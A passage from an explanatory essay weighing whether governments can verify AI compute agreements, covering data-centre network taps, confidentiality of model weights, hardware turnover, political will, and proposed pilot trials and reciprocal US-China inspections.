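Supporters say that manufacturers already sell most of the parts, that taps can be fitted to existing data centres, and that governments can begin at the edge while engineers solve the harder problems. Scher and Thiergart judge that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", provided governments are committed and monitored countries participate to some extent. Where technology is missing, they propose giving inspectors more physical access.

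The same researchers raise many of the doubts. Components that work separately may fail when combined, and nobody has tested a complete system against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues also list building computing clusters that both sides can secure as an open problem.

Confidentiality is a harder objection to answer. The facility that re-runs the work has to process the prover's original data. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for protecting such data. A state can still respond after it detects cheating, but a company cannot recover leaked model weights. Supporters reply that both sides would share control of the facility. Baker and colleagues also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack, although locations are less sensitive than model weights.

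AI hardware also changes quickly. Faster links, larger copper racks and encryption could each make a tap designed for today's clusters obsolete. Engineers can replace a retrofitted monitoring device without replacing the AI chip, but they would have to redesign and retest the device for new generations of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that governments can control chips only while a few companies make them, and that this period may be over by the time on-chip monitoring is developed.

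Monitoring may lack political will more than anything else. According to the same study, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the computing figures that developers report. In January 2025 the United States revoked the order that had required developers to report large training runs. But Baker and colleagues argue that a crisis can change governments' priorities quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear arms control. If that happened with AI, governments could use only the tools that engineers had already built and tested.

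Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Cankaya considers a working prototype the most convincing evidence and wants measurements of how much data could leak past an edge tap. Supporters would have to lower their expectations if splitters caused frequent network failures, or if the leakage approached the megabits per second that secret work requires. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and attacks by independent experts. To answer the technical doubts, testers would need to run such a trial for months on a commercial cluster, include more than one generation of hardware, let the attackers choose their own methods, and publish the failures.

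A similar test could measure how well a verifier finds hidden hardware. A government could ask analysts to locate sites it knew about but they didn't, including some below 10 megawatts. The share they found would be better evidence than the single satellite study.

Laboratory tests cannot show that rival governments would accept the monitoring. The best evidence of that would be a reciprocal trial in which the United States and China each opened one data centre to the other's inspectors and devices. The two governments could begin with a site that only answers users' requests and holds no unreleased models, which would limit what either could lose.
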